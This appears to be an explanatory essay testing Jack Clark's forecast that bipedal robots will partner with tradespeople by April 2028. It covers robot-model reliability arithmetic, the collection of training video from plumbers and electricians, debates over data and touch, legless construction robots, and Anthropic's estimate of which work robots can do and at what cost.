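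Prices and speeds are changing quickly, though. The lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 for models released in early July 2026 to $0.38 for those released in early September, and the highest speed rose more than fourfold. Better software around the model also helps. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports a higher success rate with 65% less text for the model to process. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), reusing experience from a simulation roughly halved the time a real robot needed to press a lift button.

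Leet and colleagues also estimate that the best score doubled about every 54 days from July to October. That trend can't continue to April 2028, because one more doubling would take the score from 48% to 97%, and the maximum is 100%. The trend shows that these six tasks may soon be easy, but it is little help in predicting when robots will manage harder ones, such as feeding a cable through a joist.

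Pulling cable also depends on touch, and robots' bodies may still limit them there. The fastest and strongest robots already far exceed people, according to Hindustan Times, but the roboticist Ludovic Righetti says that robot hands are less sensitive than human ones. Better sensors would probably help. When Zhou and colleagues gave Astra written force readings in a simulation, its success rate on five tasks that involve contact rose from 14% to 50%.

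### Why small errors ruin long jobs

A robot can be good at every step of a job and still rarely finish it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the robot completes *n* steps without a fault with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step job without a fault about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% of the time at 95% per step.

By the same calculation, if Helix 2.5 completed the toy task at its average rate of 56%, with 14 toys to collect, it would have dealt successfully with about 96% of the individual toys. The model without pretraining, at 9%, would have managed about 84%. On this estimate, pretraining cut the failure rate per toy from 16% to 4%, a large improvement, but 4% is still far too high for 50 steps in a row.

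A robot can do much better if it notices a failure and tries again. If it can retry each step once, with the same 95% chance of success each time, both attempts fail in only one step out of 400, and the robot finishes the 50-step job about 88% of the time. Helix 2.5 already retries failed grasps. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, the better models closed the gripper on nothing in at least about a third of their grasps but usually recovered.

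But a robot can retry only if its mistake hasn't made the task impossible. When the stronger models scored badly, it was usually because they had knocked an object off the table, bumped the safe shut too early or squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. A robot helping the electrician couldn't retry either if it dropped and broke a glass lampshade.

### How a tradesperson changes the sum

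A human partner can pick up the pen lid. Most faults then cost time instead of ending the job, so the average number of faults matters more than the chance of having none. Suppose the electrician can put right nine faults out of ten, and the tenth ruins the job:

| Success per step | No faults in 50 steps | Average faults | Job finished with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Almost never | 10 | 36% |
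| 95% | 8% | 2.5 | 78% |
| 99% | 60% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 99.5% |

The partner helps most at 95%, raising the chance of finishing from 8% to 78%. Clark's forecast of a "partnership" is therefore considerably easier to fulfil than a forecast of robots working alone.

The robot is worth having if it saves the electrician more time than its faults take to fix. If it saves half a minute on each of 50 steps, it saves 25 minutes over the job. If each fault takes two minutes to fix, the electrician loses 20 of those minutes when the robot succeeds at 80% of steps, 5 at 95% and 1 at 99%. So 95% could be good enough for light work, provided that the robot's mistakes are quick to fix.

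This sum assumes that the electrician can do something else while the robot works. If somebody has to watch it constantly in case it drops a fitting, the 25 minutes are lost. The robot therefore has to detect its own failures and ask for help. The better models in Leet and colleagues' tests did something like this when they stacked bowls. The rims were so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether or not it held one, so these models lifted the bowl slightly to check. Weaker models often let go of bowls they were already holding.

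People could also help robots remotely. 1X, a rival of Figure, plans to let owners of its NEO home robot book a remote expert for unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News. The repeated-work reading requires the robot to be mostly autonomous, which would allow an operator to step in for a minute or two an hour but not to steer it through every new room.

The electrician can also choose which steps to hand over. The models stacked bowls fairly reliably but almost never stood a bottle up, so the calculation's assumption that failures occur at random is wrong. A robot that always fails at the same step is easier to work with than one that might fail at any step, because the electrician can take over that step. The electrician would probably hand over carrying boxes and clearing the floor first, and connecting wires last.

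## Recording plumbers and electricians to train robots

On 6 October 2026 HUMXN, a data company in Minneapolis, began paying for repairs in homes where the owner lets the technician film the job. The free services are plumbing, electrical, heating and air-conditioning work, and duct and carpet cleaning, and they are offered in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami (HUMXN, 2026). The company wants to sell the recordings as training data to companies whose robots might one day help electricians with more than carrying boxes.

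The technician wears equipment that records the job from their point of view. The recordings focus on hands, tools and the item under repair, according to Tech Times' *AI Firm Offers Free Home Repairs* (2026). HUMXN says it blurs or removes faces, names, letters and screens before sharing them. Its staff review every request. A normal service call or about a day's work can qualify, but emergencies, roofing, new buildings and large renovations can't. The half-renovated kitchen in the earlier example might well be too big, so robots will probably learn more about repair than installation from these recordings.

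HUMXN pays the service company and licenses the recordings to AI and robotics companies. Its founder, Thomas Unise, says the people who create the value should share in it, but the announcement includes no promise of extra pay for the technician who wears the camera.

A week later HUMXN (2026) announced that it wanted to buy $50 million worth of data from trades, farms and manufacturers, including old service records and photographs. It also pays about $20 for each approved hour of film. At that price, the full $50 million would buy 2.5 million hours. The free repairs must cost far more per hour, because HUMXN also pays for the plumber's visit, and they may be partly an advertisement.

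HUMXN argues that laboratories can't reproduce the variety of real jobs. An air-conditioning technician in Miami meets different systems and faults from one in Minneapolis, and an old house in Chicago has its own plumbing problems. A recording of a real call also shows what the technician inspects, which tests they run, how they react to surprises and how they decide the job is done. A laboratory could build a bathroom with a leaking pipe, but somebody would have chosen where to put the leak. This is a sales pitch, but it is plausible given how much pretraining on varied recordings of people helped Figure's Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes.

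HUMXN posted on 16 October that ironworkers were sending it data from a building site, but it has not published how many hours it has. No robot maker seems to have reported training a robot on the recordings, so there are no results yet to judge the approach by. Somebody still has to label and license the recordings, train a model and test it on a robot in the sixteen months before Clark's date. The recordings may have little effect on whether his forecast comes true, though they could matter a great deal for robots in the 2030s.

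### What workers make of it

American unions don't seem to have responded to HUMXN either. They generally want a say in how employers use AI. Hsu (2026) reported in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, surveyed 1,200 workers and found that 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. A camera on a plumber's head could easily be used for monitoring, because it records every pause. But the main electricians' union, which has 900,000 members, has been campaigning against any moratorium on data centres. Data centres bring its members years of work, so for now electricians have more reason to see AI as a source of work than as competition.

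Opposition has been greater in India, where factories record workers on a large scale. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month. Her employer had given her a camera three times, and she learned what it was for only when a reporter told her. Factory workers in Delhi resisted similar cameras, according to The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*.

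An American plumber can refuse much more easily, but may not want to. One plumber's refusal would make almost no difference to whether robots learn plumbing, and $20 an hour is a significant amount for work they were doing anyway. I expect HUMXN to find enough volunteers even if most plumbers dislike the idea.

### Other ways to collect the data

Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, records other kinds of work in a similar way. It has more than 5,000 contributors in homes, restaurants, hotels and factories, according to *Asimov*, a page by its investor Y Combinator. Asimov says many of the businesses it works with cover their employees' entire salaries by having them wear its equipment. It also runs a cleaning company that offers a free first visit of three hours and then charges from $10 an hour. Hindustan Times infers that a second recording of the same home is worth less than the first.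 A co-founder of MicroAGI, which offers free recorded cleaning in New York, likewise says in The Free Press' *I Lent My Apartment to an AI Company* that he cares only about diversity of rooms, lighting, objects and even hands.

Video from a camera on a worker's head needs a lot of processing before a robot can learn from it. According to The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried*, reviewers divide it into small actions such as "pick screw" and "tighten fastener", and mark where the hand grips and when it touches something. A model can then learn from the video in two ways, according to *EgoStudy* (2026). It can learn to output movements similar to those of the worker's hand, which software tracks. It can also learn to predict how each movement changes the scene, for example that a screw will turn with the screwdriver. But a robot's arm and fingers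 don't move quite like a person's, so even perfect tracking doesn't show exactly how the robot should move.

Steering a robot by remote control avoids this problem, because the computer records how the robot's own joints move. Agibot does this in its data factory in Shanghai, and China has more than 40 state-owned centres where people operate robots through headsets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026). But remote control is slow, and a mock shop has much less variety than a thousand real homes. As a compromise, workers at Objectways, an Indian data company, wear cameras but use a pair of handheld robot-style claws, repeating a task such as unscrewing bottle tops about 100 times.

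| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Film of people at work | Hand movements and tools in many real places | Force, and how a robot should move its own joints |
| People steering robots | The robot's exact movements and camera pictures | Variety, and most of what a person would feel |
| Simulation | As many attempts as engineers can afford | Accurate contact and friction |
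| Robots already at work | Real successes and failures | Jobs that robots can't do yet |

Bipedal robots learned to walk in simulation, but simulation is much less reliable for training them to use their hands. A difference of less than a millimetre, or a tiny change in friction that nobody can measure well enough to simulate, can make a gripper drop a glass.

Robots already at work may eventually be the best source of training data. William Shi, who runs Agibot's European business, says that the more robots the company sells, the more data it gathers. But hardly any robots work with electricians now, so few can learn from doing it. Remote operators could fill some of the gap by steering robots through jobs they haven't yet learned.

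### A shortage of 100,000 years

Researchers disagree about how much data a robot needs. The best-known estimate comes from Kenneth Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who reported the conference vote on humanoids. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) argues that robots have about 100,000 years less data than language models.

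Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and pictures used to train a large model that handles both. As a rough check, someone reading 200 words a minute without sleeping would need 95,000 years to read ten trillion words. He compares this with the largest set of recordings from remotely steered robots, which held about one year of data and took a little under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

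He doesn't think internet video can close the gap. YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, but working out precise 3D movements from 2D video is extremely hard, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future.

His solution is to put robots to work sooner and let them collect data on the job. He would make them reliable enough to sell by combining AI with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate programs that engineers can test and repair one at a time, each handling a task such as planning an arm's path. His own company, Ambi Robotics, sells package-sorting machines built this way. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Over four years, they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi then used to teach its machines to stack packages too.

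Goldberg has an obvious stake in this remedy, but he too expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually and learned models to overtake the older engineering. The dispute is about when this will happen. He was still making the argument in a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner.

The 100,000-year wait already looks out of date because it assumed that data collection would not speed up. Makers shipped roughly 5,900 humanoids for data production and research in the first half of 2026. If half of them recorded for eight hours a day, they would produce nearly 1,000 years of data a year, and the wait would fall to about a century. That is still far too long for Clark's forecast, and much of the data would be repetitive or kept private by rival companies.

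A better reply is that robots may not need 100,000 years of their own data, because film of people can replace some of it. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robots got steadily better at using hands with many joints when trained on more first-person film, with only a little robot data added. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) summarises two later results. HumanScale found that film of people can teach a robot more than the same number of hours of robot data. Dyna-2 extended the training to a million hours, and the robots' performance improved.

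A million hours is 114 years, about a thousandth of Goldberg's total of 100,000 years. But EgoScale, which used more than 20,000 hours, found that the model's error in predicting hand movements fell by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled. If that pattern holds, doublings are a fairer measure of the gap than years. Going from one year of data to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings, and a million hours covers nearly seven of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the film's value, since an hour of a person's work isn't the same as an hour of a robot's, and a lower prediction error does not guarantee a more useful robot.

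Goldberg's objection to YouTube also applies less to video recorded specifically to train robots. Unidata, which sells such recordings, uses a headset that measures depth and logs the camera's position, along with extra cameras on the wrists. This makes it much easier to reconstruct a movement in three dimensions, although the tracking still gets worse when an object hides the hand.

General-purpose models also reduce the need for data. GPT-6 Astra's results with robot arms suggest that some of what a model learns from text and pictures helps it move objects, though much less when the task needs precision.

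Some of the people collecting data think they still need far more. Micro1, a Californian company, receives more than 160,000 hours of household video a month from about 4,000 people. Its head of robotics data told Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, that robots probably need billions of hours, though he sells data and so gains if customers believe this. At Micro1's present rate, collecting one billion hours would take about 520 years. Objectways can use only about half the video that people send in.

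On balance, Goldberg's number is a poor guide to when robots will become useful, but his account of what is hard is largely accurate. More video and better general models have helped robots most with recognising objects and choosing what to do, and much less with physical contact between a gripper and an object.

### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks thinks humanoids won't learn dexterity from film of people working, which is how Figure and Tesla plan to train theirs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he accepts that learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, pictures and text, but argues that in each case engineers already knew how to capture the right information. Speech recognition, for example, builds on decades of work by telephone companies to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch,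 store it and play it back, so a model that learns only from film misses much of the information that guides a person's fingers.

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she takes about four times as long, fumbling repeatedly and failing to pick up a match that has fallen on the table. Her eyes and muscles are working normally, and she can still feel the rest of her hand. Brooks also cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

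The experiment is good evidence that touch matters, but it doesn't prove that a robot needs it, because the participant eventually lit the match without it. A robot that took four times as long as a person would be a poor electrician but might still be an acceptable helper.

Helix 2.5's success in unfamiliar homes is consistent with Brooks's argument, because its tasks, such as folding towels, were gentle. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who pointed out that folding a towel needs little force, no sense of touch and a precision of only one to three centimetres. A better test of the argument would be whether a robot could learn from film to do up a shirt button or fit a small screw.

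Brooks also says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. About a year later, Hindustan Times reported that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Brooks is mostly writing about skill, and a robot may still lack the skill to use a hand that can make all the movements a person's can.

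Robots clearly have a less sensitive sense of touch than people. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti points out that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice small differences in temperature between objects. Even if somebody built a robot skin with as many sensors as human skin, programmers would still have to work out what to do with the signals.

Several groups are trying to record touch along with movement. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. When the wearer bends a finger, the robot's finger bends too, and the wearer feels the resistance at the joints. Sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record each contact, so the data links the wearer's decisions to what the sensors detected. Brooks thinks this improves on film but is still far from capturing everything a person feels.

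The start-up Human Archive sells recordings from wearable equipment that takes pictures and measures the force of touch, according to Wing VC's *Human Archive*, written by one of the start-up's investors. Unidata is testing gloves with sensors, and Meta has built the thin glove that Clark described in his newsletter. HUMXN could give such gloves to its electricians, but its announcements describe filming and don't mention measuring force. A glove thick enough to hold sensors might also dull the wearer's sense of touch, which it is meant to record.

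### Connecting a wire by feel

Suppose an electrician is replacing a wall socket. They have switched off the circuit and pulled out the old socket, but the wires are short, so they have to connect the new one a few centimetres from the wall with their hands in the way.

Electricians wiring a socket guide the bare copper end of each wire towards a small hole in the back. If the tip catches on the rim, they feel a sideways push against their fingers and tilt the wire until it slips in. When it stops sliding, they know it has gone in far enough. The screw turns easily at first, then stiffens as it presses into the copper. They tug the wire to check that it holds, then fold the wires back and press the socket into the wall. A springy resistance is normal, but a hard spot may mean that a wire is trapped.

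A camera on the electrician's head would record most of the arm movements but almost none of this. The video might look the same whether the screw had clamped the wire or missed it, so a robot that copied the movements perfectly could still leave the wire loose. A loose connection can overheat and start a fire long after the job is finished.

A robot wouldn't need 17,000 receptors to do better. A small camera on its wrist could look behind the socket, and a force sensor in the wrist could detect when the wire stopped and whether it held when the robot tugged it. Even crude force readings can help a lot, as written ones did for Astra in simulation. The hard part is probably when the wire catches sideways on the rim, because the robot has to sense a small force and correct the wire within a fraction of a second, which only a fast motor model could do.

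Brooks thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He may well be right about wiring sockets, but under the pilot and repeated-work readings of Clark's forecast, the electrician still does the wiring. Carrying boxes requires little sense of touch. Holding a light fitting against a ceiling requires some, because the robot has to give way when the electrician nudges the fitting into place, but a force sensor in each wrist would probably be enough.

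## Construction robots without legs

Builders already use robots to mark floors, drill holes and lift heavy panels, and few of these robots walk on two legs. BuiltWorlds (2026), a research company that surveys the construction industry, reports that 79% of contractors used robots on their sites to some degree in 2026, up from 29% in 2025. BuiltWorlds' own figures give good reason to doubt such a large rise in one year.

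### What counts as using a robot

The survey covered general contractors and specialty contractors, which work in a single trade such as plumbing. The published summaries don't give the number of firms that answered. The previous year's respondents had revenues from $2 million to more than $5 billion. BuiltWorlds (2026) collected the answers through an online questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes, and firms interested in robots are probably more likely to complete it. If more of those firms answered this year, the percentage would rise even if no firm had bought a robot.

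"Use" is also defined broadly enough to include the 32% of firms that had only tried a robot on at least one site, up from 12% in 2025. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) lists another 19% that use robots selectively and 16% that use them regularly across projects. No firm called robots a standard part of its operations. These groups add up to 67%, and BuiltWorlds doesn't explain the other 12 points.

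The starting figure of 29% is even less certain. BuiltWorlds' *Sentiment Around Construction Robotics Innovation Rises While Implementation Wavers* (2025) put use at 46% in 2025, down from 65% in 2024.

| BuiltWorlds' figures for robot use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report | 65% | 46% | |
| 2026 announcement | | 29% | 79% |
| Sum of the 2026 breakdown | | | 67% |

According to the summary of BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026), use rose by "nearly 45%". A rise from 29% to 79% is far bigger than that, but a rise from 46% to 67% comes close. If 46% and 67% are the right figures to compare, contractors' use in 2026 was roughly back to its 2024 level.

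The robots are used mostly for layout and scanning, which is the most useful result for judging Clark's forecast. Layout, which means marking on the floor where walls and pipes will go, accounted for 45% of uses, and scanning finished work for 35%. No other use exceeded 6%, and BuiltWorlds concludes that robots are being adopted for measurement before physical trade work. Boston Dynamics was the most widely adopted maker. Its four-legged robot Spot photographs building sites, and Boston Dynamics says it saved one contractor, Pomerleau, about 20 hours a week.

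### Who works beside the machines

Some of the best evidence of robots doing heavy physical work with a crew comes from solar farms. Maximo, a company that grew out of the American utility AES, makes a robot also called Maximo. The robot's large industrial arm picks up a solar panel and places it on its frame, and a smaller arm reaches underneath to fasten it. The robot moves between the rows on tracks, according to heise online's *Maximo robots install solar modules almost twice as fast as humans*.

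AES's *Maximo deploys solar panels in half the time at half the cost* describes an earlier version of the robot, which two people can run. One drives, and the other operates the robot and checks that everything is in place. The robot stops if its sensors detect someone in the working area. The crew no longer has to lift panels that weigh 34 to 45 kilograms.

In March 2026 Maximo finished installing 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, a huge solar project in California. Crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region, according to PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Two people at that rate would install 480 panels in a ten-hour shift, which fits the 400 to 500 the company reports.

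These are the company's figures, but output per person is the right measure because it counts the people who run the robot. Tilbury Douglas's estimate for its patrol robot left out the handler. The contractor pays for each installed panel, as an AES executive explained in Oitzman's *Transforming solar farms* (2025). If the robot breaks down, the contractor may fall behind schedule but doesn't pay for an idle machine.

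Rosendin, an electrical contractor, uses different robots to install solar panels. ENR's *Rosendin Electric deploys custom robots to install solar panels* reports that the company cut a crew from four people to two, and that the operators carry emergency switches on their hips. The robots weigh several tons, so they couldn't work in a kitchen, but they already work alongside the contractor's crews.

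Bedrock Robotics' excavators need less help. In August 2026 the company announced that its excavators were digging with nobody in the cab on sites in Texas and Nevada, after a year of human-supervised tests. A site manager sets the plan, and the software chooses the digging movements. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that the system alerts a person if the excavator gets stuck and has to react when water trucks drive up.

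The human operators move to more difficult work. Eric Cylwik of Sundt, one of the contractors, says in ENR's *Bedrock Robotics excavators remove 65,000 cubic yards of dirt on Southwest project* that the robot takes over a routine task that would otherwise occupy people 12 hours a day, seven days a week. The operator and the robot work together only loosely, and may be at opposite ends of the site. Bedrock doesn't seem to have published a price. So far it supplies only new excavators that it has fitted out and tested itself, but it expects its system to be running on its partners' own machines by the end of the year.

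Only about 3% of firms regularly use autonomous heavy machinery, according to BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026). BuiltWorlds doesn't include these machines in its figures for jobsite robots.

Indoors, Dusty Robotics' small FieldPrinter prints a building's digital plan on the concrete floor at full size, accurate to about 1.6 millimetres. One operator positions and calibrates it. Once their firms have approved the plan, electricians, plumbers and carpenters build from the printed lines. Dusty Robotics' *The Construction Robot That Prints Your Model on the Floor* reports more than 300 million square feet printed so far, in over 1,000 buildings. Contractors pay for the days they use the robot, plus access to the software and training, according to Dusty Robotics' *Pricing*.

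The printer finishes before most of the tradespeople start, so it hardly works with them, but it can still affect their work. Dusty's chief executive says in Autodesk's *Digital Builder Ep 138* that one mechanical crew doubled its productivity because the robot had printed everything in advance and the crew had an open floor to work on.

Hilti's Jaibot comes closest to the electrician's work in the kitchen example, because it drills holes in ceilings. The contractor loads a digital plan, and a surveying instrument locates the robot. An operator steers it from place to place by remote control, and at each stop it drills every hole within reach, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Hilti's BIM-enabled construction jobsite robot helps contractors tackle labour shortage challenges*.

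On a health authority's building in Austin, Texas, one operator used a Jaibot to drill 355 of the 378 holes for electrical work on the lower level in 12 working hours. That is about one every two minutes, and nobody had to climb a ladder. The contractor's own account, R-O's *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary*, doesn't explain what happened to the other 23 holes. The robot can't reach ceilings above 5 metres.

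DeWalt, the toolmaker, sells a similar robot for drilling floors in data centres. A contractor can buy it with a tablet and a guiding station, and hire an engineer to run it, according to Thorpe (2026), in *DeWalt Debuts Hole-Drilling Autonomous Robot “Boris” for Data Center Construction*. In *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026), DeWalt reports 99.97% accuracy over more than 230,000 holes. At that rate, the robot would drill 50 holes without a mistake 98.5% of the time. General-purpose AI models controlling robot arms are far less reliable, but DeWalt's robot only has to drill holes.

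### The case for two legs

Clark used to be more doubtful about bipeds. In 2025 he wrote that a specialised Amazon robot that puts items on warehouse shelves "should temper our expectations for bipedal robots", at least in the short term. But he added that he would have to take this back if bipeds arrived alongside a generally capable AI. The journalist Key (2026), who quotes both remarks in an essay on the shape of robots, suggests that Clark may now expect AI to remove the obstacles. That would fit his argument at Oxford.

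The usual argument for legs is that people built the world to suit their own bodies. Builders climb stairs, ladders and scaffolding, and Key finds it hard to imagine a machine doing all this without a human shape. Clark made a related economic argument in 2023, writing that real growth from AI comes "when you don't need to design for robots". A contractor could put a biped to work without changing the building.

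A second argument is that one machine could do many jobs. Nick Hegeman, Maximo's chief commercial officer, inadvertently supports it in PV Tech. He says each specialised robot changes how a contractor plans, buys and organises its work. He thinks taking on ten suppliers at once would be impossible, and recommends starting with one. A contractor that could buy a single robot for all ten tasks would avoid most of this trouble.

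However, much of this is an argument for arms and good software. A robot on wheels can hold a drill made for a human hand as well as a biped can, and BMW chose a wheeled humanoid for its Leipzig plant. Legs matter only for getting to the work. Today's humanoids handle ladders and scaffolding badly, so their legs are mainly useful on stairs, doorsteps and rough ground, and a four-legged robot can manage many of those.

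### The case for other shapes

A robot on wheels or tracks can stand still without balancing. This makes drilling much easier, because a wide, heavy base absorbs the push of the drill. Wheels also need fewer motors than legs, so they should be cheaper and have less to break. (The price of a complete robot is another matter, since a small biped costs much less than an excavator.)

Machines designed for one task are also fast and accurate, and contractors in the BuiltWorlds survey mentioned accuracy more often than any other benefit. Thibault (2026) writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines that do repetitive tasks have had the most success on building sites for years, though he thinks this is starting to change. The newer products don't necessarily have legs either. In November the contractor MasTec agreed to use the start-up Gritt's robotic attachments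 for construction equipment, according to Thibault (2026) in *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*.

Matvey Boguslavskiy, a hardware researcher whom Key interviewed, expects the economy to use robots of many shapes. If a machine is efficient enough, the savings will pay for redesigning the workplace around it. In his 2023 argument, Clark assumed that people would want to avoid that expense.

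The London start-up All3 plans to redesign buildings to suit its robots. Its system combines design software, factories that make the parts, and four-legged robots that assemble them on site. The robots are supposed to walk out of a shipping container, collect their tools from it and start work. All3's chief executive, Rodion Shishkov, says in *AI is moving onto the construction site* (The Infinite Loop by Nebius) that every building has to suit the limits of today's robots.

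All3 expects to start on a block of small flats in Koblenz, Germany, in early 2027. It claims that its designs can cut costs by up to 30% and construction time by up to half, and Shishkov predicts that the company will eventually need only a tenth to a twelfth of the usual labour. These are a start-up's hopes for a system that has not yet put up a building. If the project goes roughly to plan, people will be working on a site with legged robots a year before Clark's date, but those robots will have four legs, and his forecast is for bipedal ones.

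### A new office and an old house

The better shape depends mostly on how often the robot repeats a task. Suppose an electrician takes five minutes to mark and drill a hole in a ceiling. A drilling robot takes two minutes per hole but needs an hour to set up. A general-purpose robot, on legs or wheels, takes four minutes per hole but needs only five minutes of instruction. All these times are invented except the drilling robot's two minutes per hole, and no general-purpose robot can yet do the job reliably.

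| Holes | Electrician alone | Drilling robot | General-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 355 | 29 hours 35 minutes | 12 hours 50 minutes | 23 hours 45 minutes |

On a new office building, the drilling robot is much better suited to the work than a biped. There are hundreds of similar holes to drill, the floors are wide and flat, and somebody has already made a digital plan. The building may also have a hoist to move the robot between floors. A biped could still be useful for odd jobs, such as clearing up or carrying boxes to a room that a wheeled robot can't reach. Josef Chen, who runs a restaurant robotics company, compares humanoids to the pick-up truck on a building site, which people keep for its flexibility while other machines do the serious work.

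An occupied house suits a general-purpose robot much better. An electrician might drill only ten holes, and there is usually no digital plan to load. There isn't room in the hallway or the van for one robot that drills, another that carries and a third that holds light fittings. Key makes the same point about household chores, which would otherwise need separate robots for ironing and cooking.

It is less clear that this robot needs legs. In a ground-floor kitchen, a narrow robot on wheels could do everything a biped could, once somebody had put a ramp over the doorstep. A column could raise its arms to the ceiling, which a small biped like the 130-centimetre Douglas couldn't reach. But the wheeled robot couldn't get upstairs unless the electrician carried it. A four-legged robot could climb the stairs, but it would need a long arm to help much with a ceiling, and its long body would be awkward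 on a small landing.

Two legs are therefore easiest to justify for repairs upstairs in an old house, where nobody will alter the building for a robot and each task comes up only a few times. This counts against Clark's forecast, because robots are easiest to introduce by April 2028 in the places where legs help least. An old house is also one of the hardest places for a biped to work, and no maker has shown one routinely carrying things up the stairs of an occupied house.

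### If the robots come on wheels

Tradespeople could easily have useful robot partners by April 2028 without Clark's forecast coming true, because he specified bipedal robots. Some building crews had such partners before he gave the lecture, so without the word "bipedal" he would have been predicting something that had arguably already begun. Two months before the lecture, Maximo completed its 100 megawatts at Bellefield, a commercial project where people and robots shared the work.

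A failure of this kind could mean different things. If wheeled robots with general-purpose AI were fetching and holding things for electricians in unfamiliar houses, Clark would have been right about the AI and wrong only about the legs. If contractors just had many more drilling robots and floor printers, that would support his 2025 scepticism, because those machines succeed by avoiding most of the problems a general-purpose robot has to solve.

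The spread of other robots probably makes a pilot with a biped more likely, because contractors who have tried one robot will be more willing to try another. Regular paid work is harder to win, because a biped would have to compete with machines that already drill, lift and measure well, and justify its price on the jobs they don't do.

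## Anthropic's estimate of what robots can do and what they cost

*What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do the work in 34% of US working hours, but can do it more cheaply than a person in only 0.3%. Anthropic, Clark's own company, published the study on 30 September, four months after his lecture. It covers robots of every shape, including driverless taxis, so it doesn't test his forecast directly, but it does put prices on robots' work, which he never did.

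### How the ratings work

The researchers took about 900 occupations and the 19,000 tasks that make them up. They used Claude to help judge whether today's robots can do each physical task, and how far somebody would have to adapt the surroundings first. Each task received one of four ratings:

| Rating | Where robots can do the task | Share of physical work | Share of all working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
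| E0 | Nowhere yet | 26% | 12% |
| E1 | Surroundings built for the robot, such as an assembly line | 50% | 23% |
| E2 | Orderly human workplaces, such as a warehouse | 22% | 10% |
| E3 | Unstructured environments, such as a street | 2% | 1% |

Physical tasks take up 46% of working hours, and robots can do 74% of them. The shares for E0 and E1 come from El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), a guide to the study's charts. E3 accounts for about 1% of all hours, and E2 makes up the rest.

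The rating depends on the place as much as on the movement. Carrying boxes would be rated E2 if robots could do it only in a tidy warehouse, and E3 if they could also do it in a half-renovated kitchen. Two thirds of the work that robots can do is rated E1, which is of little use to an electrician because a customer's kitchen can't be set up like an assembly line.

Anthropic combined the task ratings into a score from 0 to 3 for each occupation. Taxi drivers scored highest, at 2.2. Most of the ten highest-scoring jobs in Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* involve driving something, such as a tractor, a forklift or a delivery van. The job closest to a building trade is operating pavers and rollers. So the little work that robots can do in unstructured environments is probably mostly driving, which doesn't require legs or hands.

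### Where the trades come out

The study's key findings don't single out electricians, plumbers or carpenters, but they mention general repair, which has a lot in common with all three trades. Anthropic found that robots can do little of this work even in highly controlled environments. Dagens PS explains that repairers need nimble fingers and have to deal with unplanned situations. Wiring a socket in an old wall requires both skills just as much.

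A low score for repairers is weaker evidence against a robot helper, though, because it averages over all the tasks in the job, including the delicate ones that a human partner would keep. The score for people who assist electricians and carpenters would be a better guide, since these assistants spend more of their time carrying and holding things. By the definitions alone, that work would fall between E1 and E2 for most robots. For Clark's forecast to come true, at least some of it would have to reach E3, or contractors would have to keep their sites orderly enough for E2.

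Construction looks much more exposed to robots in a rival index. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) listed 16 capabilities that robot makers are working on and 52 abilities that jobs require, such as manual dexterity. They had an AI model rate how closely each capability relates to each ability, and averaged 20 ratings for every pair. An occupation scores highly if its most important abilities are closely related to the robot capabilities. Pile-driver operators scored highest of 774 occupations, and construction was among the most exposed kinds of work.

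The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's ratings concern robots that somebody has already demonstrated. Sartor and colleagues ignore cost, safety rules and the limits of current robots, and describe their index as an upper bound. One of the capabilities that most affected their ranking was physical collaboration and assistance, which is roughly what Clark predicted. The index shows that such a robot would have many uses in building work, but gives no reason to expect one by 2028.

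### How far to trust the ratings

The 34% is an estimate; nobody measured it on real sites. According to *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), the researchers used Claude to assess the content of jobs, the time each task takes, robots' abilities and the costs, and in some cases inferred an ability from an example of similar work.

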